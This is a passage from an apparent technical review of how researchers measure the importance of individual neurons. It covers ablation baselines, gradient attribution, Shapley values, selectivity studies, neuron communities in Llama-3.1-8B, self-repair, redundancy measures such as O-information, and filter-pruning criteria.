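Replacing a neuron's activation with zero can give a different result from replacing it with its average. Suppose the activation is 0 on 90% of examples and 5 on the rest, for an average of 0.5. Replacing it with zero affects only the examples on which the neuron fires. Replacing it with the average affects every example and sets the activation to a value it never normally takes. If the activation instead always stays between 9 and 11, zero is the more drastic replacement because it removes a constant of about 10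 that later layers may depend on, whereas the average removes only the variation around that constant.

In image networks, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with the average did significantly more damage than replacing them with zero. Many of the ReLU neurons in those networks may have resembled the first example, though they didn't test this. Arora and colleagues mainly used averages in language models, because zeros can put a model in a state that real text never produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the average as different doses of the same intervention. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report the replacement value they used.

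### Estimating the effect from gradients

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Removing them one at a time would take 458,752 runs for every text. Attribution estimates all the effects at once, usually by multiplying each neuron's activation by a gradient:

attribution = a × ∂F/∂a

F is the outcome of interest, and ∂F/∂a is the rate at which it changes with the activation a. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and F rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, its attribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the estimated drop in F from setting the activation to zero.

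The estimate is exact if F changes at a constant rate, but it can be far off otherwise. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and each unit of a neuron's activation adds 2 to the correct token's lead in score. With an activation of 2, the lead is 4 and the correct token has a probability of 98.2%. Raising the activation slightly would barely change that probability. If F is the logarithm of the probability, the gradient is 0.036 and the attribution is 0.07. But setting the activation to zero lowers the probability to 50%, which reduces F by 0.675, more than nine times the estimate.

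Integrated gradients, a more careful method, averages the gradient over several steps between zero and the neuron's actual activation. With enough steps, it gives the correct answer of 0.675 in this example, but with the ten that Arora and colleagues used, it gives 0.58.

They got better results from a method called RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. RelP holds parts of the model fixed, such as the attention weights and the number that normalisation divides by, so that the rest behaves linearly. It also splits the credit in a gated neuron between the two readings that the neuron multiplies. The gated neuron described at the start had an activation of 2.64. Crediting each reading with the full amount would give a total of 5.28, whereas RelP gives each of them 1.32.

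### Conductance and Neuron Shapley

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a measure called conductance that gradually changes the network's input instead of a single activation. For an image network, the input might start as a black image and turn into the real one in small steps. At each step, we multiply the change in the neuron's activation by the current gradient, then add up the results:

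conductance = sum over steps of (∂F/∂a × change in a)

Like integrated gradients, conductance avoids relying on one point where the gradient may be close to zero. It also corrects for activation that doesn't depend on the input. A neuron that always outputs 5 because of its bias can have a large attribution, but its conductance is zero because its activation never changes.

Neither method deals well with neurons that can replace each other. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time if it has at least one of two neurons and 50% of the time if it has neither. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, so both seem useless.

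Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2020, corrects this with a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among team members. It averages the drop in performance from removing each neuron across every possible order of removing the neurons one at a time. In the example, the first removal has no effect and the second lowers performance by 40 percentage points. Each neuron is removed second in half the orders, so each gets a value of 20. Even ten neurons have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice researchers estimate the average from a sample.

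### Do selective neurons matter more?

Many researchers assumed that a neuron responding mainly to one class must be important for the task. Morcos and colleagues tested this by removing neurons from three image networks and measuring the rank correlation between each neuron's selectivity and the resulting increase in error. The correlation is 1 if both measures rank the neurons in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed.

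In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Depth may partly explain this correlation, because filters in early layers were less selective and removing them did more damage. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, they found the negative relationship mostly in the early layers and not in the later ones.

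Morcos and colleagues measured the error over all classes together. This tests whether selective neurons matter more for average performance, but it could easily miss a neuron that matters a great deal for just one class.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked for such neurons by removing filters one at a time and recording the accuracy for each class. In a network that recognised 365 kinds of places, one filter responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes changes the overall average by just 0.06 points, so the earlier study could hardly have detected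 it.

When a filter is removed, accuracy on the worst-affected of 365 classes will fall somewhat by chance. With 200 test images per class, if removing a filter changed the result on 5% of images at random, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst-affected class would typically lose about 5 percentage points. But removing any one of more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Removing random mixtures of filters reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by less, which is further evidence that the filters themselves had specialised.

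Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a filter's selectivity was a poor guide to how removing it affected overall accuracy. But they describe the relationship between selectivity and the accuracy loss in the worst-hit class as particularly strong. A simple model that used only a filter's selectivity for each class predicted which class would lose the most accuracy 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

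The sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights predicted both kinds of damage. This partly answers the question, raised in the 2018 review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, of what predicts a neuron's importance if selectivity doesn't.

How much one filter matters also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a version in which dropout switched off random filters in the last convolutional layer during training. Removing single filters from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, because the information was spread over more filters. Filters in the preceding layer became more important to individual classes.

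### Training networks with less selectivity

Removing neurons from a trained network can't show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place, because it learned with those neurons present. Removing one neuron at a time can also miss a property that many neurons share. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which removing single neurons showed no benefit from selectivity, but removing several together showed a mild one.

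In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 without lowering accuracy below its original level. Even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy, and the strongest reduced it to about 25%.

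The penalty could make each neuron unselective while still leaving a weighted sum of neurons that responds to only one class. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective weighted sums they could find, and the selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty increased. The penalty had therefore not simply moved selectivity from single neurons to weighted sums.

These results show that image networks can perform well with much less selectivity than they usually learn, but selective neurons may still matter in networks trained the ordinary way. A network that has learned a bed filter may depend on it to recognise bedrooms, even if a network without one might recognise them by other means.

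Selectivity may also matter more early in training than later. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective neurons did more damage in the first passes through the data than in later ones, and that suppressing selectivity early on impaired learning. If so, some selective neurons in a trained network could be left over from an earlier stage when the network depended on them more.

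In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues compared several measurements on the same neurons. They trained three small networks on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and items of clothing. For each network, they mapped the neurons, placing those with similar activations close together. They then coloured the map by how strongly each neuron responded to an example image, how selective it was, and how much its removal affected a particular class. The three colourings highlighted different groups of neurons, and the researchers concluded that no single measurement was enough to describe a neuron's role.

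The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak because it relies on comparing coloured maps by eye. The maps show activations for a single image of a class but ablation effects across all test images of that class, so some of the differences between them could come from the choice of image. The study can show that the measurements don't always pick out the same neurons, but not how closely they agree.

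### Circuits for grammar and state capitals

Researchers can test importance differently in language models, by choosing one behaviour and looking for a group of neurons that produces it. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

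They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit and replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages. The outcome m was the correct verb's lead in score over the incorrect one. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit removed and everything else left in place. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to perform the task.

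Suppose the lead is 5 with all neurons, 1 with none, 4.6 with only the circuit and 1.2 with everything except the circuit. The faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9, and the completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. With around 200 neurons chosen by RelP, both scores were nearly perfect. A neuron that appears at two positions in a sentence is counted twice in these totals. The sentences followed four simple templates, so agreement in ordinary text may involve more neurons.

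Circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits in which each number in the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream was counted as a neuron. Each of these numbers mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer, so a researcher who studied only these numbers could wrongly conclude that the behaviour is spread over most of the model.

Some single neurons also had large effects. Arora and colleagues asked a chat-trained version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Varying one neuron's activation between zero and twice its usual value changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions.

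Groups of neurons had more specific effects. For the question about Dallas, the researchers selected 23 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activations altered the top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state.

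### Finding groups without choosing a behaviour first

Arora and colleagues had to choose in advance which behaviours to study. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues first searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, then investigated what each group does. Most of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

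They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they measured each neuron's contribution to the most likely next token as the absolute value of its activation times its gradient. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, leaving out the last two layers because their results were noisier.

The next step was to connect neurons that often appeared in the top five for the same prompts. Raw counts would favour neurons that appear often for any reason, so the researchers used a z-score, which measures how far a count is above what we would expect by chance. Here is an example with a million prompts:

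| Pair | Frequency of each neuron | Expected joint count | Actual joint count | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 49 |

Neurons A and B appear together about 200 times as often as C and D, but barely more often than chance would predict from their individual frequencies. C and D appear together 50 times as often as chance would predict. Shilov and colleagues kept only connections with a z-score of at least 8 and a joint count of at least 5.

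A standard algorithm then divided the network of connections into communities, groups of neurons with unusually strong links to one another. The researchers ran it with six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were important on more than 20% of prompts, since these would not distinguish one behaviour from another.

### Testing whether a community is necessary and sufficient

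Neurons can appear together without doing anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They set activations to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, changing both to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.37, and swapping them gives 1.76.

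A community had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers:

- Removing the community changes the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing every neuron in those layers except the always-on ones also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Keeping only the community and the always-on neurons in those layers preserves it, with a KL divergence of at most 0.2.

Without the test that removes nearly every neuron, a community could appear sufficient in layers that didn't matter for the prompt, because keeping any handful of neurons there would preserve the prediction.

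One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, helps the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after the article "an". Removing these neurons changes the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

To see how generally this holds, the researchers took 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them:

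| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers was enough to preserve most predictions. But removing only the six studied neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in these layers. This may be because other neurons there make words that don't fit more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

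### Why removing one neuron can have no effect

Shilov and colleagues then tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. They had already removed the other neurons in the six layers, apart from the always-on ones, so those neurons couldn't make up for a missing member. These are some of the results, with each neuron named by its layer:

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
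|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| Only 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest of the six, since keeping it and removing the others prevents most of the damage. But removing only that neuron makes almost no difference. The paper compares the group to redundant voting, where several members support the same result and no single vote decides it.

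Someone who removed these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered, although together they largely determine the next word. A small effect from removing one neuron therefore shows only that the network's output changes little without it when everything else is intact, not that the neuron has no role.

Other communities depend heavily on a single neuron. In one community of seven neurons that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore can't assume that every important community has redundant neurons, and they have to test combinations to find out.

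### How much the communities explain

The method found thousands of communities. Some complete fixed phrases such as "each other", while others close brackets, add or multiply. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by behaviour and put 42% in the category for common phrases. The 3% that dealt with grammar covered 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained, because grammar matters in so many texts. These labels are less reliable than the ablation results, and Shilov and colleagues say some may be wrong or too broad.

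On 10.3% of the test prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure falls to 8.7% if a community has to explain at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Explaining a layer here means only accounting for what that layer adds to a prediction, so a community can explain one layer while the other 31 remain unexplained.

Some of these successes would happen without meaningful groups. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each one's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities still explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The same experiment compared ways of choosing the neurons in the first place:

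| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation × length of output weights | 2.7% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |

Choosing the most active neurons worked no better than shuffling. A neuron can be very active but have little influence on the next token, and accounting for the size of its output weights barely helped.

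A low share of explained prompts may reflect the method's limits, so it doesn't show that the rest of the model's behaviour is spread over huge numbers of neurons. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last position in each prompt, so they would miss neurons that process the numbers in "2+5=" at earlier positions. The algorithm also placed each neuron in only one community per setting, even if it belonged to several. Attribution can miss relevant neurons too. Of 28 neurons already known to help with addition, only 17 were among the 40 with the highest attribution in their layer.

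### Self-repair

Several neurons in the "an" community support the same result, so they back each other up. Removing part of a network can also change what other parts do in a way that compensates for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that trains a network to cope with missing parts.

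*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied the removal of single attention heads instead of whole layers. The models compensated for a missing head across the full range of training text, but the compensation was incomplete and noisy. Part of it came from a small set of neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write.

Suppose a head adds 3 to a token's score, and later neurons respond by subtracting 1. Removing the head removes the 3, but the neurons also stop subtracting 1, so the score falls by only 2. An ablation would underestimate the head's own contribution by a third, even though no other component replaced it.

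Normalisation can also hide part of the effect, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* lists it among the causes researchers have found. Suppose the stream is (3, 1), and the model divides both entries by the square root of their average square. The first entry becomes 1.34. If we remove a component that had added 1 to the first entry, the stream becomes (2, 1). The divisor also shrinks, so the first entry becomes 1.26 rather than the 0.89 it would have been with the original divisor.

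Most of this evidence comes from removing attention layers and heads, so it doesn't show how often networks compensate for a single missing neuron. They could also compensate in that case, because normalisation responds to any change in the size of the stream and later neurons can react to whatever an earlier neuron wrote. Researchers can measure a neuron's direct contribution by removing it while holding the later layers at their original activations. They can find its backups by removing it, then checking which other components have become more important.

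## How to choose measurements that do not repeat one another

Researchers use "redundancy" both for measurements of a single neuron that give the same information and for neurons that back each other up, such as the six that help Llama-3.1-8B continue after "an". When two measurements are redundant, we can report just one. Redundancy between neurons doesn't show up in scores that we calculate for each neuron separately, so we have to measure the neurons together.

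### Measurements that follow from other measurements

Logic or algebra can show that some measurements are unnecessary before anyone collects data. The scheme of fluid, detection and trigger neurons, which keeps only four of 12 combinations, is an example. Once we know how the inputs occur and how strongly each affects the output, few options remain for the change in frequency:

| Inputs occur | Impact of each input | Frequency from input to output |
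|---|---|---|
| together | low | same or falls |
| together | high | same |
| separately | high | rises |
| separately | low | none, because the neuron never fires |

The change in frequency adds information only when the inputs occur together and each has a low impact.

This holds only at the extremes. Suppose either of two inputs can activate a neuron alone, and each is on 10% of the time, with both on 8% of the time. The inputs mostly occur together and have a high impact, so the table predicts no change in frequency, but the neuron fires 12% of the time, compared with 10% for each input. The change in frequency is therefore still worth measuring for real neurons.

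The three cosines of a gated neuron also constrain each other. Write p for cos(w_gate, w_out) and q for cos(w_in, w_out). The cosine between the two reading vectors must then lie in the range

pq ± √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

If p or q is exactly 1 or −1, the square root is zero and the third cosine equals pq. Gerstner and Schütze therefore treat two cosines as enough in prototypical cases, where every cosine is close to 0, 1 or −1. Orthogonal output is an exception, because the third cosine can be anything from −1 to 1 when p and q are both 0.

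Most neurons aren't prototypical, so the third cosine can also be surprising in other classes. If p and q are both 0.5, it can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron atypical if its two reading vectors aren't related in the way its class would suggest. In OLMo-7B, 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons and 604 of the 847 depletion neurons are atypical, because their reading vectors have a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5. Fewer than 1% of neurons in the conditional enrichment, conditional depletion and proportional change classes are atypical. So the third cosine is worth reporting for enrichment, depletion and orthogonal output neurons, but adds little for the others.

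### The scaling symmetry

We can multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number c and divide its output weights by c without changing what the network computes:

ReLU(c·w_in·x + c·b) · w_out/c = ReLU(w_in·x + b) · w_out

Suppose w_in has length 5 and w_out has length 2. If we multiply w_in by 10 and divide w_out by 10, the lengths become 50 and 0.2, but the neuron has exactly the same effect. The product of the lengths is 10 in both cases, so it is a better measurement than either length alone.

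Rescaling also doesn't change the activation frequency, the cosine between w_in and w_out, or the skew and kurtosis of the pre-activation. It does multiply the bias and the average pre-activation by ten, so we should divide both by the standard deviation of the pre-activation before comparing them between neurons.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the weights, favours scaling the two vectors to equal length. Leaving out the bias, the penalty in the example is proportional to 25 + 4 = 29. Rescaling both vectors to a length of 3.16 reduces it to 20, the lowest value possible with the same product of lengths. If training reaches this balance, reporting both lengths adds nothing to reporting one.

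The symmetry isn't exact for smooth activation functions. Swish(2) is 1.76, while twice Swish(1) is 1.46. In a gated neuron, scaling w_in up and w_out down by the same factor still leaves the output unchanged, but the length of w_gate affects how sharply the gate opens, so measuring it adds information.

### Measurements that move together in practice

Other measurements are related but not exact duplicates. For example, a lower bias reduces both the average pre-activation and the activation frequency of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

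If a neuron's pre-activation follows a Gaussian distribution, its activation frequency depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation, so reporting both this ratio and the frequency is redundant. The neuron fires 16% of the time if the ratio is −1 and 2.3% if it is −2. But suppose the pre-activation is −1 on 99% of tokens and 5 on the rest. The ratio is −1.57, which would give a frequency of 5.8% for a Gaussian, but the neuron fires on only 1% of tokens. The actual frequency differs most from the Gaussian prediction for neurons with rare, extreme values, which are often the ones researchers want to find.

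Gerstner and Schütze found that the kurtosis of a neuron's vocabulary projection was highly correlated with the size of its skew, so they used only kurtosis to find prediction and suppression neurons. Part of this correlation is mathematical, because kurtosis is always at least 1 plus the square of the skew. For example, a skew of 22 requires a kurtosis of at least 485.

However, a high kurtosis doesn't require any skew. If a neuron raises the scores of 50 tokens by 1, lowers those of 50 others by 1 and leaves the remaining 49,900 unchanged, the kurtosis is 500 and the skew is 0. The correlation between the two therefore also reflects the fact that trained neurons tend to have their most extreme scores on one side. We can drop the size of the skew but keep its sign, which kurtosis doesn't capture and which helps distinguish promoting tokens from suppressing them.

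Two measurements can also be weakly correlated over all neurons but strongly related in a small group. Gerstner and Schütze compared their six classes with the categories that Gurnee and colleagues defined by output weights. Prediction neurons, one of those categories, make up 0.4% of all neurons in OLMo-7B but 22% of the neurons in the depletion class. Both kinds are most common in the last layers, so their position may explain part of the overlap. Comparing neurons within a single layer would test this.

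### Mutual information with the class

For redundancy between neurons, we need to know what information each neuron carries. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, measured this in image classifiers with the mutual information between a neuron's activity T and the class of the image Y:

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

H(T) is the entropy of the neuron's activity, or how uncertain we are about it before seeing the image. H(T | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the class. Voita and colleagues used the same quantity for neurons that respond to position.

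Amjad and colleagues mostly counted a ReLU neuron as on or off. Its entropy then depends only on how often it is on, so we don't need to report both. The entropy is 1 bit for a neuron that is on half the time and 0.08 bits for one that is on 1% or 99% of the time. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a neuron that is on for 1% of images has at most 0.08 bits of information about the class, however reliably it indicates that class.

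They also proposed a measure of selectivity based on KL divergence. It compares the distribution of a neuron's activity on one class with its distribution over all images, and takes the largest difference for any class. This measure is never smaller than the mutual information, but the two can rank neurons differently. Here are two neurons in a network with ten equally common classes:

| The neuron fires on | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
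|---|---|---|
| every image of one class and no others | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits |
| every image of five classes and no others | 1 bit | 1 bit |

(The paper claims that the two measures are equal only when both are zero, but the second row is a counterexample.)

### Copies and combinations

Two examples from Amjad and colleagues show what can go wrong when we score neurons separately. Both examples have two equally common classes. In the first network, neurons A and B are copies of each other, and both are on exactly when the image belongs to class 1. In the second, A and B are independent, and the image belongs to class 1 when exactly one of them is on.

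| Relationship between A and B | Information from A | Information from B | Information from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Exactly one on | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both copies get the highest possible score, although we could remove either one and compensate by adjusting the other's output weights. The two neurons in the other network each score zero because either one alone predicts the class no better than chance, even though together they determine it completely.

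KL selectivity can fail in a similar way. If one class is particularly easy to recognise, every neuron in a layer may get its score from that class. Keeping only the neurons with the highest scores could then leave a network that recognises this class and confuses all the others.

### Removing neurons in order of their scores

To test whether these scores indicate importance, Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by score and removed more and more of them, starting with either the highest or the lowest scores. They used small, fully connected networks trained on images of handwritten digits, images of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, and averaged each result over at least 35 networks.

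When all the neurons in the digit network were ranked together by mutual information, removing the lowest-ranked neurons did more damage than removing random ones. The difference was very large in networks trained with dropout. Mutual information therefore seemed to be a worse guide to a neuron's importance than random choice.

Ranking the neurons in each layer separately changed the result. In most layers of the ReLU networks, removing neurons with high mutual information did more damage than removing those with low mutual information. The same was generally true of KL selectivity.

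The two results are compatible because the layers differ. Neurons in the second layer had more information about the class, but much of it was redundant, so the network could lose many of them. Neurons in the first layer had less information individually, but the second layer depended on them. A small invented example shows the pattern:

| Layer | Mutual information of three neurons | Damage from removing each |
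|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Second | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1, 2, 3 |

The rank correlation between information and damage is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six neurons. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Amjad and colleagues think this also explains why Morcos and colleagues found selectivity to be a poor guide to importance. It can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues still found a negative relationship when they analysed some early layers separately.

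The results within layers also have exceptions, as the relationship was weak in networks with sigmoid activation functions (S-shaped curves between 0 and 1) and in those trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Redundancy among neurons also limited how much a ranking could show. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons had to be removed before the network lost its ability to classify images, but keeping 100 of those neurons preserved full accuracy.

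### Partial information decomposition

Amjad and colleagues suggest dealing with redundancy through partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010. For two neurons, it splits the information about the class into four parts. Redundant information R is available from either neuron, unique information U_A or U_B is available from only one of them, and synergistic information S is available only from both together. The parts satisfy three equations:

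I(A; Y) = R + U_A

I(B; Y) = R + U_B

I(A, B; Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

R is 1 bit for the two copies, and S is 1 bit for the neurons that determine the class only together. The other parts are zero in both cases.

Most cases are less clear, because three equations can't determine four unknowns. Suppose there are four equally common classes, and A and B are independent neurons that each provide one of the two bits needed to identify the class. We would probably say that each neuron has 1 bit of unique information, but Williams and Beer's original definition of redundancy makes R and S both 1 and leaves no unique information, which also satisfies the equations. Researchers have proposed other definitions, so anyone who reports such a decomposition needs to state which one they used.

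The number of parts also grows quickly. Two neurons give four parts, three give 18, and four give 166, which makes the method impractical for whole layers.

### O-information

A more practical alternative is O-information, which reduces a group of any size to one number. For a set Z of n variables, it is

Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + sum over all variables j of [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)]

Ω is positive if redundancy dominates and negative if synergy does. In both examples, the three variables are A, B and the class. For the two copies, all the entropies are 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. For the neurons that determine the class only together, each variable has an entropy of 1 bit, while each pair and the full set have an entropy of 2 bits, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

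O-information doesn't require a definition of redundancy, but it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. In the example with four classes, it is 0, which could mean that both are absent or that they are equal. It also treats the class like any other variable, so a positive value doesn't show that the shared information is useful for the task. For example, three identical neurons that are on half the time and carry no information about two equally common classes give Ω = 1.

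In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) applied O-information to 20 small networks that classify handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. To find the groups of neurons with the most redundancy and the most synergy within each layer, they tried every group of six, then enlarged the best ones one neuron at a time.

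Redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy the last. Clauw and colleagues note that this seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues, who found signs of redundancy in later layers. But a layer can contain both very redundant and very synergistic groups, and a search for extreme groups doesn't show what is typical. The networks also differed in size, and Amjad and colleagues inferred redundancy from ablations instead of calculating it.

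Clauw and colleagues then reset the networks to their initial weights and retrained only the most synergistic neurons, leaving the others frozen. Accuracy fell less than when they chose neurons at random or by mutual information, two methods that did about equally well. This suggests that synergistic groups are good at learning the task, but it doesn't show that the original trained networks depended on them.

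The method of estimating entropy may also miss some synergy. It converts each variable to a Gaussian distribution and then uses the correlations between pairs. In the example where two neurons determine the class only together, every pair of variables is independent, so a purely Gaussian estimate of synergy would be zero.

### When rankings agree

A simpler check for duplicates is to compare the rankings that different measurements produce. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared the rankings from six methods of finding the neurons most relevant to a concept, such as a part of speech. Each "neuron" was one of the 768 numbers in a layer's output vector in BERT or one of two similar models.

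One study used intersection over union to compare the top 10 to 50 neurons chosen by different ranking methods. Probeless ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between words with and without a concept. Other methods train a classifier to recognise the concept and rank neurons by their weights in the classifier. In BERT, the overlap between Probeless and one of these classifiers reached 66%, which corresponds to about 40 shared neurons in two lists of 50. Random lists overlapped by less than 3%.

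Only the most similar pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, though the abstract gives that figure for the methods in general. Probeless had the highest average overlap with the other methods, at 27%. Its overlap with a method that also uses activations without training a classifier never exceeded 30%. Similar methods can therefore rank neurons differently, so we can't identify duplicates from their formulas alone.

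High agreement between two measurements is a reason to drop one of them. Fan and colleagues treat agreement as a sign that a method has found the right neurons, but it is weak evidence of this if the methods share a flaw. Two of the six methods train almost the same classifier, and their overlap reached 64%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of near-identical methods could outvote a better one.

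### Pruning criteria that look different

Many criteria for choosing which filters to prune from image networks are almost interchangeable. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) compared four criteria based on the size of a filter's weights or its distance from other filters. Within most layers, the rank correlations between the criteria were above 0.9. In one layer of the VGG16 network, all four gave the same eight filters the lowest scores, in slightly different orders.

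The sum of a filter's absolute weights and the length of its weight vector can largely repeat one another. One explanation is that the trained weights in a layer approximately follow a Gaussian distribution. For a filter with d weights and a standard deviation of σ, the sum is then about 0.8σd and the length is about σ√d. Every filter in a layer has the same d, so both measurements mostly reflect the scale of the weights.

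Between layers, d can differ, and the two criteria can then disagree:

| Layer | d | σ | Sum of absolute weights | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 576 | 0.02 | 9.2 | 0.48 |
| B | 2,304 | 0.01 | 18.4 | 0.48 |

Two criteria disagree about how layers compare if, for example, the filters in layer B score twice as high as those in layer A on one criterion but the same on the other. Huang and colleagues found such disagreements when they ranked all the filters in VGG16 together.

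Criteria based on gradients, activations or batch normalisation often ranked filters differently from those based on weight size, but not in every layer. One batch normalisation criterion correlated with weight size above 0.9 in some layers and much more weakly in others. A high correlation in one layer therefore isn't enough reason to discard a measurement in every layer.

Scores can also be too close together to be useful. If four filters have lengths of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92, their order means very little. Huang and colleagues took a VGG16 network whose filters had similar lengths within most layers, removed a random 10% from each layer and retrained it. Over 20 repetitions, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 72.7%. Filters with nearly equal scores may therefore not be equally important, although some of the spread could come from randomness in the retraining.

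Criteria can agree with one another and all be wrong, so researchers need an outcome to compare them with. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) compared several quick criteria with a ranking based on removing each filter. A gradient-based estimate came closest to this ranking, and rescaling scores within each layer greatly improved comparisons between layers. *Blending Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) proposed combining criteria within each layer, accounting for how differently they rank the filters. Huang and colleagues point out that combining criteria that give nearly the same ranking brings no benefit.

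### A procedure for choosing measurements

We can combine these findings into a procedure. It is a synthesis, and none of the studies above tests it as a whole.

1. Drop any measurement that the architecture fixes, such as fan-in in a dense layer.
2. Compare neurons only with others in the same layer, for example by converting each measurement to a percentile, as Gurnee and colleagues did.
3. Remove algebraic duplicates, and replace measurements that change under rescaling with ones that don't.
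4. Calculate rank correlations between the remaining measurements in several layers, and look closely at any pair near 1 or −1.
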